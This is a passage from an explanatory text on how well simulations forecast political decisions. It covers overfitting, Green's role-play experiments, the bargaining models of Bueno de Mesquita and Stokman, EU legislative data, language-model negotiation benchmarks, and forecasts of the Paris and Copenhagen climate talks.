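A model overfits when its settings capture chance features of the cases used to build it. Brown and colleagues deliberately created an example by taking a run in which development happened to fill the north-western of two equally attractive areas and treating it as history. The model that generated this history put 35 percent of development in the right places on average, because many of its runs filled the other area. They then built a false model by adding a lakeshore on the western edge and making residents prefer to live near it. It put 64 percent in the right places. A back-test on that one history would have chosen the false model, which would then have predicted development in the west in every later forecast.

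The danger is greatest when a model has as many adjustable settings as cases. The analyst's model of regulatory delay began with one setting. If she adds an adjustment for technologies owned by private firms and another for talks with more than a hundred parties, she has three settings for three regimes and can match every delay exactly, whatever caused it. Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta point out in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (2006) that agent-based models can have so many adjustable settings that almost any output is possible. Matching a general fact, such as that rules lag behind technology, is then a weak test.

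Leave-one-case-out testing gives some protection. The analyst fits her model to all cases but one, predicts the missing case, and repeats this for each case. By her original start dates, the delay was 25 years for both the NPT and the GDPR. The Paris Agreement entered into force 28 years after governments set up the UN's climate science panel in 1988. If the model uses a single delay, the average of the other two cases, its prediction is off by 1.5 years for the NPT, 1.5 for the GDPR, and 3 for Paris.

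Those errors look small, but she already knew all three outcomes when she chose the starting dates. Leaving out a case does not remove its influence on those choices. The test also has to leave out related cases together, because a model adjusted to fit the Copenhagen summit already contains some information about Paris.

Trying many versions and reporting the best has the same effect as adding settings. If twenty versions each guess at random on three yes-or-no cases, each has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (7/8)^20, or 93 percent. With six cases it would be 27 percent. Real versions resemble one another, so the true figures would be lower, but a reader who is told only about the best version can't adjust for the others that were tried.

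Language models make it very easy to produce new versions of a simulation. When Andric had each agent keep a private notebook with five headings, such as concessions made and issues still open, agreement rose from 1 in 180 runs to 141 in 180. An analyst who knows that the real governments signed will find good reasons to prefer the version with the notebook, but she would probably find the notebook artificial if they had not signed.

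Preregistration limits this freedom. Before the first scored run, the analyst publishes a dated plan listing the cases, the codebook, the model and its instructions, the number of runs, the score and the baselines. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* describes a conflict-forecasting contest in which the organisers supplied the evaluation measures and the benchmark models used to judge every entry. Preregistration offers weaker protection in a back-test, because the analyst knows how the cases ended and may have tried them in private. Only predictions about the future remove that doubt. Le and colleagues found just three failed policies recent enough to be free of leakage, so one wrong answer among them would move balanced accuracy by 17 points. They have therefore stored 68 dated predictions about pending policies, which they will score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

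### Right outcome, wrong mechanism

Brown and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, which is getting the outcome right, from process accuracy, which is getting it right for the right reason. Policy advice requires process accuracy. A score based on the outcome cannot tell the crisis model of the NPT apart from the shared-interest model, because both produce a treaty in 1968.

Political scientists use process tracing to separate such rival explanations. They work out which intermediate events each explanation predicts, then look for those events in the record. If the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 drove the treaty, the planned NATO nuclear fleet, which was the main obstacle to it, should have lost American support soon afterwards. But Washington went on promoting the fleet for about two years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this delay had a probability of 0.2 under the crisis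 model and 0.6 under the shared-interest model. The delay would then favour the shared-interest model by three to one. The signing of the treaty favours neither model, because both predict it. One such piece of evidence is not decisive, since the crisis may still have influenced the treaty slowly.

Le and colleagues describe a simulation that identified the right actors but the wrong mechanism. The policy was a US pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power. Agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other, without seeing the other's proposal. In reality, NVIDIA contributed $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they were two of six firms that made separate commitments to a federal programme. An official who trusted the simulated mechanism might wait for companies to form partnerships on their own, even though a public body brought these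 companies together.

Transcripts need particular caution because the arguments in them may have no effect on the result. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with language models, points out that an agent's decision rule lies in model weights that nobody can inspect. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, ten agents made 270 attempts to persuade one another over ten rounds. Le and colleagues found that every agent ended with the position it had first given when questioned alone, so the debate does not explain the prediction.

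A simulation can also take plausible steps to an implausible outcome. In a scenario about electricity shortages, one of the models Andric tested made varied moves and softened its position in 93 percent of runs, but all 15 runs ended without a deal. The analyst therefore has to check the steps and the outcome separately. She should look mainly at what the agents did, such as when each dropped a demand, and compare the dates and concessions with the archives. She can also rerun the simulation without the messages between agents. If the outcomes stay the same, persuasion did not produce them.

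### A checklist for published back-tests

1. Does the list of cases include failed negotiations, and did the researchers fix it before running anything?
2. Which result would have counted as a miss? If the codebook does not say, treat the match as an illustration.
3. Could the outcome have reached the simulation through its documents, its estimates of what each party wanted, or a model's training data?
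4. Does the study give a probability or a full spread of results for each case? "Within our range" means little without the width of the range.
5. Which baseline did the simulation beat, and by how much? If the study names none, try the base rate or the average position yourself.
6. How many independent cases are there? Count treaties, not runs or clauses. For n hits without a miss, calculate 0.05^(1/n).
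7. How many settings could the researchers adjust, and did they score the simulation on any case that they had used to adjust them?
8. How many versions did they try, and does a dated plan show which one they meant to report?
9. Did they compare intermediate steps with the record, including steps that a rival explanation would predict?
10. Does a second run give the same answer? Le and colleagues set their hosted models to be as repeatable as possible, and identical requests still produced different predictions a fifth of the time on their smallest test.

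## How well simulations have reproduced known political decisions

Few published back-tests would meet every item on that checklist, but the ones below come closest. In the oldest, students acted out real disputes under false names, without equations or computers.

### Students acting out real disputes

When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, Contact Energy, a private rival, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to predict how those companies would behave in the new market. The executives acted so differently in the game from how they expected the market to behave that the company ignored the result. According to one of its managers, the game's prediction turned out to be correct. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tells this story and then describes a proper test of the method.

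Green disguised six real conflicts and listed possible decisions for each. Twenty-one game theorists predicted what the parties had decided, as did 290 people without special training who relied on unaided judgement. Another 933 people role-played the disputes in groups of about six, and each group's decision counted as a forecast. The role-players were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent, and the untrained people 28 percent.

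The figures that later writers usually quote come from *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), which drops one of the six cases. In that case, about policy on a drug called Panalba, the parties did not interact, and Armstrong had argued a year earlier that role-playing works best when they do. Over the other five cases, game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, unaided judges 27 percent and role-players 61 percent. Choosing at random would have given about 28 percent. The exclusion is defensible, but it removed the only case in which game theorists did best. The averages with and without Panalba imply that game theorists were right about 80 percent of the time on that case, compared with 76 percent for role-players.

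Critics suggested that the remaining cases might not suit game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three cases of the kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight cases, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Student role-players |
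|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| Sports players' pay claim | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| New retail arrangement | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Hostile telecoms takeover | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Investment in new plants | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Employee's grievance | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Cross-border water dispute | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
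| Nurses' pay dispute | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average of the eight | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

The role-players did best in every row, which was not what people had expected. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners beforehand, and they typically expected game theorists to be right 50 percent of the time and role-players 40 percent. One plausible explanation is that a person thinking alone has to imagine how each side would react to the other's last move, while role-players react to each other directly.

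Repeating the role-play also helped. The most common decision across the runs of a conflict matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. If we count conflicts rather than forecasts, we can be 95 percent confident that the role-play's true hit rate is above 53 percent, which is well above chance.

### Doubts about the cases and the answers

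The eight conflicts are ones that a single researcher happened to find, so they are not a representative sample. Green concedes that choosing situations with readily available information may have favoured some methods over others. The conflicts are also small. Only the water dispute, in which Iraq and Syria massed troops over the Euphrates in 1975, was between governments, and it had two main parties and a mediator. The role-players' 90 percent on that dispute is encouraging, but it is one case, and it did not involve drafting a treaty with a hundred other delegations or getting one through a senate.

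The lists of possible decisions are a more serious weakness. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was compiled after the conflict had ended, so the real outcome was certain to be on it. A list written before a negotiation may omit the eventual outcome. A short list also excludes most wrong predictions. In the water dispute, for example, the role-players could choose only war, an attack on the dam, or a voluntary release of water by Syria.

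Even with the list of options, it was not always clear which answer was right. Green asked five people to rate from 0 to 10 how useful each option would have been as a forecast. In three conflicts, including the water dispute, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened, and their agreement was only 0.25 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The methods still ranked in the same order when scored by usefulness. Role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and game theorists' 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for a random choice.

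The comparison also didn't fully test game theory, because the game theorists were unpaid volunteers, most spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast, and there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. Those who took longer did no better. The experiments show that knowing game theory doesn't improve a quick judgement, but they leave open how well an explicit model would have done.

Independence is another concern, because Armstrong had supplied three of the original cases and had long recommended role-playing. He also discloses that, because he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, he promised with the editor's permission to accept it if Green answered their substantive concerns reasonably. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it makes a replication by a sceptic more valuable than a fourth batch of cases from the same researchers, and Armstrong himself asked for one.

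Armstrong also recalls a small test of role-playing on a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and a publisher. Unaided judges estimated a 12 percent chance that the talks would end in cancellation of the contract, while role-playing gave an estimate of 42 percent. The contract was cancelled. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.34 for the role-play and 0.77 for the judges. Both forecasts would count as misses if scored only on the more likely outcome, because both put the chance of cancellation below 50 percent.

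### How two bargaining models work

Formal models cost less to rerun than simulations with students and can handle far more actors. Political scientists have repeatedly tested two of these models against real decisions.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, has sold forecasts from a bargaining model since the early 1980s and presented a newer version in his book *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009). The model takes three inputs for each actor: its position on a scale, usually from 0 to 100; its influence, meaning the pressure it could exert if it tried; and the issue's salience, meaning how willing the actor would be to set other business aside for it. Experts on the subject supply the numbers. The example below, with invented figures, concerns how intrusive a treaty's inspections should be.

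| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 50% | 20 |

Effective weight is influence times salience. B has half of A's resources but cares twice as much, so their weights are equal. The weighted average of the three positions is (80 × 50 + 20 × 50 + 40 × 20) / 120, or about 48, which would be the forecast if nobody changed position.

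The model then lets the actors change their positions. For each pair, it calculates whether either actor would gain by pressing the other for a concession, given the support each could expect from everyone else. C's position is closer to B's than to A's, so in a conflict B could expect a weight of 70 against A's 50. A may therefore prefer to offer a concession, say from 80 to 60, which lowers the weighted average to 40. Actors do not know how tough their opponents are, so they estimate this, revise the estimate after seeing how the others respond, and bargain again from the new positions. The newer version adds a number for how willing each actor is to compromise rather than hold out. Bargaining ends when the actors expect to lose by continuing, and the forecast is the weighted centre of their positions at that point.

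The Dutch sociologist Frans Stokman and colleagues developed the Exchange Model, which uses the same three inputs but has actors change their positions in order to trade. Suppose two governments with equal influence are negotiating a law's deadline and subsidy. The northern government wants 100 on both, and the southern one wants 0 on both. The northern government's salience is 0.8 for the deadline and 0.2 for the subsidy, while the southern government's is 0.2 for the deadline and 0.8 for the subsidy.

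Without a trade, the weighted averages are 80 for the deadline and 20 for the subsidy. If the southern government agrees to support 100 on the deadline in exchange for the northern government supporting 0 on the subsidy, the northern government gains 20 points on the issue it cares about more and loses 20 on the other, a net gain of 20 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = 12. The southern government gains the same. The model searches for all such trades between pairs of actors, sets the terms so that both partners gain equally, and carries out the trades with the largest gains first. When no worthwhile trades remain, its forecast is the weighted average of the new positions.

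In this example, trading pushed both results to the ends of their scales, whereas pressure from a stronger coalition moved the inspections forecast only from about 48 to 40. The two models can therefore produce very different forecasts from the same inputs. Trades can also hurt third parties, since a government that wanted a deadline of 80 and a subsidy of 20 would be worse off on both issues.

### The claim of 90 percent accuracy

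Journalists and publishers often describe Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts as 90 percent accurate and credit the figure to the CIA. The figure comes from *FACTIONS and Policon* (1987), a now-declassified article by CIA analyst Stanley Feder. Policon was the company that supplied the model, and FACTIONS was the agency's own version. Starting in 1982, CIA analysts applied the model to scores of political questions in more than thirty countries, and Feder reported that about 90 percent of the forecasts were accurate.

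The same article reported that forecasts by the agency's traditional methods were also accurate about 90 percent of the time, so the model had no advantage on that measure. Feder argued that the model's advantage was its more specific forecasts. He wrote that both methods usually hit the target, but the model hit the bull's-eye about twice as often. He also described cases in which the model was right and the analysts who had supplied its inputs were wrong.

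These forecasts were made before the events, so hindsight could not have shaped them, which makes them stronger evidence than most of what is discussed here. But a figure of 90 percent for two quite different methods suggests that many of the questions were easy, or that the standard for "accurate" was generous. A government that has kept its policy for ten years will usually keep it for another six months. Without the list of questions and the scoring rule, a reader cannot tell how often "no change" would have been right. Many of the later forecasts went to private clients, so outsiders cannot check how many were wrong.

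Ideally, anyone testing Bueno de Mesquita's model would use the program that produced his famous forecasts, but it was commercial, and for a long time outsiders could not use it. In *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) rebuilt the older model from its published descriptions and had to work out steps that the descriptions left unclear.

### Many models on the same EU laws

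*The European Union Decides* (2006) reports the fairest test of competing models. A team led by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König identified 162 disputed issues in 66 EU legislative proposals. For each issue, they asked officials and diplomats close to the talks to place every member state, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale, and to estimate how much each cared about it. These experts also placed the final decision on the same scale, and usually the result if no law passed. The book's contributors then ran their models on the same data.

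In the comparison by Schneider and colleagues, the weighted average made the most accurate predictions. The Exchange Model did not beat it, but came closer than a version of Bueno de Mesquita's model of threats. The models of formal voting rules did poorly, although they included the most institutional detail. Even the most accurate models missed by an average of more than 20 points on a 100-point scale.

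A weighted average might do so well because, when everyone badly wants some law to pass, it gives nearly the same forecast as a standard theory, the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose an actor with position p gains K − (x − p)² from a deal at x, where K is the value of having any deal at all. The Nash solution predicts the x that maximises the product of all the actors' gains, each raised to the power of that actor's weight w. This is the same as maximising the sum of w × log(K − (x − p)²). When K is large, the logarithm is close to log K − (x − p)²/K, so the best x is roughly the one that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances, which is the weighted average.

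The average may also have had an unfair advantage. Jonathan Slapin argued in *Measurement, Model Testing, and Legislative Influence in the European Union* (2014) that errors in the experts' estimates hurt some models more than others. A voting model may predict that the outcome equals the position of one pivotal government. If the experts misplace that government by 20 points, the forecast is wrong by 20 points, even if the theory is true. An average over fifteen governments changes little, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Slapin's simulations showed that an average can predict better than a voting model even when the formal rules did decide the outcome. Leinaweaver and Thomson replied the same year, in *Testing Models of Legislative Decision-Making with Measurement Error*, that bargaining models kept their lead when the tests allowed for such errors.

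The result is strong evidence about forecasting but weaker evidence about how the EU works. An analyst who wants only the most likely text should start from the average, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the voting rules changed, because it is calculated without them.

The Exchange Model's defenders also object that the 66 proposals contained 162 issues, or two or three in a typical proposal, which leaves little to trade within each one. A test that treats each law separately will miss any trades between laws, such as a concession on fisheries in return for one on car emissions.

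Later versions of the data make the earlier result harder to dismiss as luck. The second version contains 331 issues from 125 proposals and covers the years after the EU's enlargement in 2004. Thomson used it in *Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (2011), where a compromise model again beat one based on formal procedure. The third version raised the total to 363 issues from 141 proposals. Bueno de Mesquita tested his newer model on EU data in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) and reported that it beat its competitors in most tests. The outcomes had been public for years and he was testing his own model, so others need to confirm the result. Sprinz and colleagues later used both his model and the Exchange Model to forecast the Paris talks before they began.

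### Language models as negotiators

Language-model agents don't need experts to reduce every government to three numbers, but hardly anyone has tested them against known political decisions. *Validation Is the Central Challenge for Generative Social Simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) found that 15 of the 35 studies it reviewed checked only whether their simulations seemed plausible. The other 20 made some further check, though not necessarily against real events. Agent-based models have long been hard to validate, even though a modeller can read their rules, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the problem worse.

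*Digital Pantheon*, the simulation of Flemish coalition talks, is one of the few that produced a full text and compared it with the real one. Van Mulders and colleagues ran the negotiation three times, which produced 2,629 provisions. Another language model then checked each provision against the agreement the real parties signed in 2019. It found 9.9 percent of them in full, 35.9 percent in part, and 54.2 percent not at all.

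The agents did better on general aims than on details. Many of the simulated provisions missing from the real agreement were budgets, deadlines, percentages or institutions that the agents had invented, such as a target of 1.15 percent of national income for education. Across education, 23 percent of the simulated provisions were in the real agreement and 52 percent were partly in it. On finance and the budget, where an agreement consists largely of figures, 1 percent were in it. The researchers also traced each provision back to the party manifestos. About a fifth of the provisions had no source in a manifesto or a party's opening statement, and three quarters of those were missing from the real agreement. This check is perhaps the study's most useful product, because an analyst can make it before the outcome is known.

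It is hard to say whether 9.9 percent is good, because the study has no baseline. An obvious baseline would be a list of the largest party's manifesto promises, with no simulated negotiation. Parties that win office usually put many of their promises into the coalition agreement, so this list might match the real agreement as well as the simulation does, or better. The researchers leave it to future work to compare their system with simpler versions and to have human experts check the automatic grading.

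The scoring also measures only how much of the simulated agreement appeared in the real one, not how much of the real agreement the simulation predicted. A system that produced only ten easily predicted provisions could score 100 percent. The scoring also treats a provision that contradicts the real agreement the same as one that the real agreement doesn't address. For instance, one simulated deal strengthened the equality body Unia, while the real one moved away from it.

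The simulation did rank the parties' influence correctly, with the largest, N-VA, ahead in all three runs. But the researchers had given N-VA's model the job of drafting the agreement and had told it how much voting power each party held, so N-VA was likely to come out ahead. A deal was also certain, because the drafter had to produce one. By contrast, the agents in Andric's simulated negotiations had to reach agreement by their own moves. They rarely succeeded, and neither the models' built-in reasoning nor ready-made notes on the state of the talks changed how often they did.

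*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of six language models with those of students, not with historical decisions. Groups of students at American universities had played governments, companies and other bodies in four simulated crises involving the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Given the same briefings and menus, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second.

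Picking at random from menus of that size would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance. Part of the drop occurred because the wildfire exercise, on which models and students agreed most, had only one round. It supplied 18 of the 63 decisions in the first round and none of the 45 in the second.

No one knows how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, and the models' agreement with the students should also be compared with that rate. The study is a useful warning that language models may not be able to replace human players in a tabletop game, particularly as the game goes on. It cannot show whether the models or the students are closer to what governments would do, because these students, unlike Green's, were not tested against real decisions.

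### GPS-Bench, the largest test so far

GPS-Bench, which Le and colleagues released in September 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to score language-model simulations of policy against the historical record. Its 1,233 laws, bills and other instruments come from 350 publishers' websites, and a curator checked the official source of each. Human annotators coded 679 cases for the main tests. Systems may learn from policies before 2024 but are tested only on later ones. The researchers deliberately chose an old model as the main predictor, a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ends in September 2021.

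The table shows the main results. Guessing scores 0.50 on balanced accuracy. The F1 score combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Prediction | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will it pass? (balanced accuracy) | Jurisdiction alone | 0.86 |
| | Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| | Bill and earlier events | 0.89 |
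| | Many agents, contaminated | 0.96 |
| Whom does it affect? (F1) | One joint prediction | 0.39 |
| | Separate agents | 0.28 |
| | Small model trained on the benchmark's records | 0.62 |
| Does it help or harm them? (F1) | One joint prediction | 0.77 |
| | Separate agents | 0.65 |
| | Agents after three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

Splitting the work among agents made both predictions about stakeholders worse, probably because the answers depend on comparing stakeholders. A typical policy affects only about five of the 34 stakeholder types, but an agent asked about its own interests tends to answer that it is affected. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers for the same reason that it harms the platforms, and a single prediction covering everyone can take that into account. Training helped more than conversation did. After a small open model was trained on older records,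 its score for predicting whether a policy helps or harms stakeholders rose from 0.60 to 0.72 on a separate set of human-coded cases.

Le and colleagues report in an appendix that their bill summaries reveal the outcome for most American bills, even though they removed phrases such as "signed into law". This may inflate the passage scores in the table. When models saw only the title and jurisdiction of 329 American bills, their balanced accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. That test is also harder because a title contains little information and a purely American set removes most of the easy differences between jurisdictions. Still, the drop from 0.80 is large enough that the higher score is not good evidence of forecasting skill.

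Using an old model also does not guarantee that it has no knowledge of the outcomes being tested. The researchers asked several models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later. A version of GPT-3.5 with a supposed 2021 knowledge cutoff got four right, though some of these may have been good guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, got all six. A low score on these questions does not rule out such knowledge either, because a small model that got only one of the six right still reproduced many later events when it generated them freely.

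Predicting how actors respond to a policy proved much harder than predicting whether it helps them. When choosing from 15 actions, such as complying, lobbying or suing, the best model reached an F1 of about 0.25 with the actor's earlier record, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply". This may be the most discouraging result in the study, because a governance simulation is mostly a sequence of such actions. The alliances that agents form are also sensitive to their instructions. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, agents agreed on 77 joint projects, none of which paired an American actor with a Chinese one. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 projects did. Either run alone would mislead a reader about how firm that division was.

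The study also reports an earlier back-test, which it now treats as superseded. Agents received neutral descriptions of 48 decisions about AI from 2023 to 2025 and predicted 77 percent correctly, including 95 percent of the clear cases and 66 percent of the hard ones. But when a decision was partial or still pending, the scoring counted any probability between 25 and 75 percent as correct, so a forecaster who always answered 50 percent would have been marked correct on all of those.

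In the same back-test, the researchers reversed the decisive fact in five real cases, and all five predictions reversed too. For example, the predicted chance of adoption for a frontier-AI safety bill that had failed rose to 82 percent when the description placed the bill a week after a catastrophic AI attack. This suggests that the agents were not simply repeating outcomes they had memorized, though it cannot show that 82 percent is accurate.

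Too few bills have failed to allow a clean test of whether the system can predict passage. Adoption is known on the day it happens, but a bill counts as failed only when the session ends, which can take two years. Of 87 bills introduced after January 2025, 19 had been decided and had usable background evidence, and 18 of those had passed. Two international measures bring the number of failures to three. The first clean test will come after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when the 68 stored predictions can be checked against outcomes. If those bills fare like earlier AI bills in Congress, one or two will become law, and the test will be whether the system predicted which ones.

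## The Paris Agreement as a test case

Sprinz and colleagues posted three sets of predictions about the Paris Agreement's text in October and November 2015, before negotiators had finished writing it. The conference opened on 30 November. The predictions are a forward test, so hindsight and leakage are much smaller worries than they are for the NPT.

### Forecasting the text

One set of predictions came from a survey. In September 2015, two members of the team, Steffen Kallbekken and Håkon Sælen, asked 105 people who followed the talks closely what the agreement would contain. Thirty-nine replied, about a quarter of them negotiators. (The figures in the later analysis are 38 of 104.) Each respondent picked a point on each of 13 scales, and the average of their answers was the pooled forecast.

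The other two sets came from the bargaining models from the previous section. In the Exchange Model, parties trade concessions across issues, while in Bueno de Mesquita's newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, they press one another on one issue at a time. The researchers reduced the world's governments to 16 countries and blocs and estimated their positions from interviews and 185 documents. They ran two versions of the Exchange Model, one allowing trades between any two issues and one allowing trades only within groups of related issues, such as finance.

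The table shows the forecasts beside the scores that the researchers later gave the agreement, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Issue | Pooled experts | Exchange, any trade | Exchange, related issues | Predictioneer's Game | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing effort between rich and poor | 39 | 38 | 35 | 58 | 50 |
| Checking emission cuts | 43 | 44 | 58 | 50 | 70 |
| Legal form of emission cuts | 60 | 45 | 51 | 53 | 70 |
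| Legal form of adaptation | 44 | 79 | 79 | 60 | 50 |
| Adaptation institutions | 52 | 65 | 65 | 67 | 50 |
| Amount of climate finance | 17 | 60 | 41 | 55 | 20 |
| Who pays | 33 | 39 | 21 | 27 | 20 |
| Funds reserved for adaptation | 30 | 53 | 68 | 66 | 40 |
| Loss and damage | 29 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Strengthening pledges over time | 42 | 30 | 43 | 35 | 65 |
| Goal for 2050 | 29 | 69 | 58 | 47 | 10 |
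| Goal for 2100 | 33 | 91 | 86 | 85 | 80 |
| Advance review of pledges | 42 | 7 | 9 | 47 | 20 |
| **Average error** | **14.9** | **24.4** | **18.6** | **19.5** | |

Individual experts missed by 20.8 points on average, compared with 14.9 for the pool. Sprinz and colleagues compared the methods with a sign test, which counts the issues on which each method came closer and calculates how often coin flips would produce a count at least as lopsided. The pool beat the individual experts on all 13 issues, a highly significant result. It beat the Predictioneer's Game on nine of 13, but a count at least that lopsided would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The Predictioneer's Game and the better version of the Exchange Model were each closer on six issues and tied on one.

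The one clear result is less informative than it looks because, as with Brier scores, the error of an average forecast can never exceed the average error of the individual forecasts. The pool therefore could not have done worse than the experts did on average on any issue, however little they knew. The gap of about six points is still informative, because it shows that the experts erred in both directions. Counting how many of the 38 experts beat the pool over all 13 issues would have been a harder test.

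The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. Predicting 50 on every issue would have given an average error of 18.8 points, about the same as the better version of the Exchange Model and slightly less than the Predictioneer's Game, even though both models needed positions, influence and salience for 16 parties. The people who built the scales may have helped this constant prediction a little by placing the likely compromises near the middle. The pooled experts did better than the constant, with an error about a fifth smaller. The study also does not score the weighted average of the parties' opening positions, which the Exchange Model calculates as its first step and which beat the bargaining models on EU laws.

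### Three predictions beside the agreement

Two thirds of the experts chose the legal form for emission cuts that governments adopted, a binding agreement that requires each country to have a target and report on it, but not to meet it. The Predictioneer's Game gave a value of 53, with a 95 percent interval from 44 to 63. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita noted before the conference that this interval excluded the combination of a binding agreement and non-binding targets.

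The model's intervals were also too narrow on most other issues. Its published forecasts covered 11 issues, and the agreement's score fell inside the interval on three of them, including one where it was exactly on the edge. If these were 95 percent intervals in the usual sense, ten or eleven of the scores should have fallen inside.

Among the financial issues, the Exchange Model did worst on the amount of climate finance. Stokman and Thomson (2015), in *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations*, predicted a consensus on more than $350 billion a year by 2030. In the survey, 95 percent of experts expected either no new target or an unspecified increase above the existing $100 billion, and they were right. Governments agreed only to set a new goal, of at least $100 billion a year, before 2025. In 2024 they settled on $300 billion a year by 2035, which was fairly close to the model's figure.

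The predicted mechanism was also wrong. *What game theorists predict for a Paris climate deal* (Pashley, 2015) reports that the model had vulnerable countries giving up compensation for climate damage in return for the larger sum. In the real agreement, they got an article on loss and damage but no new sum, nearly the reverse of the predicted trade.

The experts also predicted the goal for 2100 badly. More than a third expected no goal, and fewer than a third expected a numerical one. Governments agreed to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which the researchers scored as net zero. Stokman and Thomson had predicted net zero. The Predictioneer's Game deserves less credit for its 85, because the researchers had left this issue out of its published forecasts for lack of data and added it when they later compared the methods.

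They had also rerun both models with a common set of estimates of each party's influence, so some numbers in the table differ from those published in 2015. The rerun doesn't seem to have made the models look more accurate. The Exchange Model's published forecasts, listed in Sprinz and colleagues' presentation of 18 November 2015, were off by 23.8 points on average, compared with 24.4 for the equivalent version in the table.

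That presentation also reports how closely the three methods' forecasts agreed before anyone knew the result. The experts' forecasts correlated only weakly with those of the Exchange Model (−0.18) and the Predictioneer's Game (0.12). The two models' forecasts correlated at 0.65, but this was weak evidence that either was right because the models largely shared the same input data. Combining methods that disagree this much can help. Averaging the experts' forecast with that of the better Exchange Model would have given an error of 14.0 points, slightly less than the experts' alone, although nobody chose that combination in advance.

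These numbers don't measure whether the models could predict an agreement, because the survey had no question about whether there would be one. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita wrote that an agreement "may indeed be feasible" by the end of 2015 or shortly afterwards, and Pashley reports that Stokman and Thomson felt "cautious optimism". These phrases aren't probabilities, so they can't be given Brier scores.

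### Copenhagen, the paired failure

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for rich countries. It ended with the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text that the conference only "took note" of. *Copenhagen and the Consequences* describes a planned green climate fund, a mechanism against deforestation "without further specification", and a review in 2015. Governments were meant to turn the accord into a binding treaty by the end of 2010, but they did not do so.

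Both modellers had predicted this. Grist's *The computer has spoken* (2009) reported in August that Bueno de Mesquita expected the talks to fail. He told ABC7 News, in *Hoover scholar predicts U.N. climate conference failure*, to expect "a feel-good agreement" with no teeth. Stokman forecast a weak, voluntary deal with slightly deeper pledges and a limited fund for adaptation. In his model, two issues would block anything more: whether the new treaty would extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make cuts that others could verify.

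People without a model expected the same. The Grist article *Lower expectations for Copenhagen, says Foreign Affairs journal* (2009), published three days before Grist's article on Bueno de Mesquita, reported that Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations called the odds of a comprehensive treaty "vanishingly small". A base rate would also have done well on Copenhagen. Only one of the 14 earlier annual conferences had adopted a treaty with binding targets, which suggests a probability of about 7 percent. By 2015 the same calculation gave one in 20, or 5 percent, and a forecaster who relied on it would have been badly wrong about Paris. Before Paris, governments had planned to conclude a treaty at only two conferences, Kyoto and Copenhagen. They succeeded at Kyoto, so counting only those two gives a base rate of 50 percent.

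The Exchange Model is the best candidate for a single model that can produce both Copenhagen's failure and Paris's success, since the same researcher applied it to both conferences and the forecasts leaned the right way each time. But its output for the two years looks rather similar. The 2015 results again included serious obstacles over how to divide the effort between rich and poor countries, how to check emission cuts, and who should pay. The first two closely resemble the issues that had blocked Copenhagen. Such obstacles led to a forecast of failure in 2009 but cautious optimism in 2015, so part of the difference may have come from the modeller's judgement.

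Stokman and Thomson also forecast that an agreement in Paris would be "far more difficult to achieve" if negotiators dealt with finance separately from the other issues. Governments reached an agreement, although the researchers later found evidence that negotiators had dealt with finance fairly separately and that the version of the model with this restriction predicted the text better.

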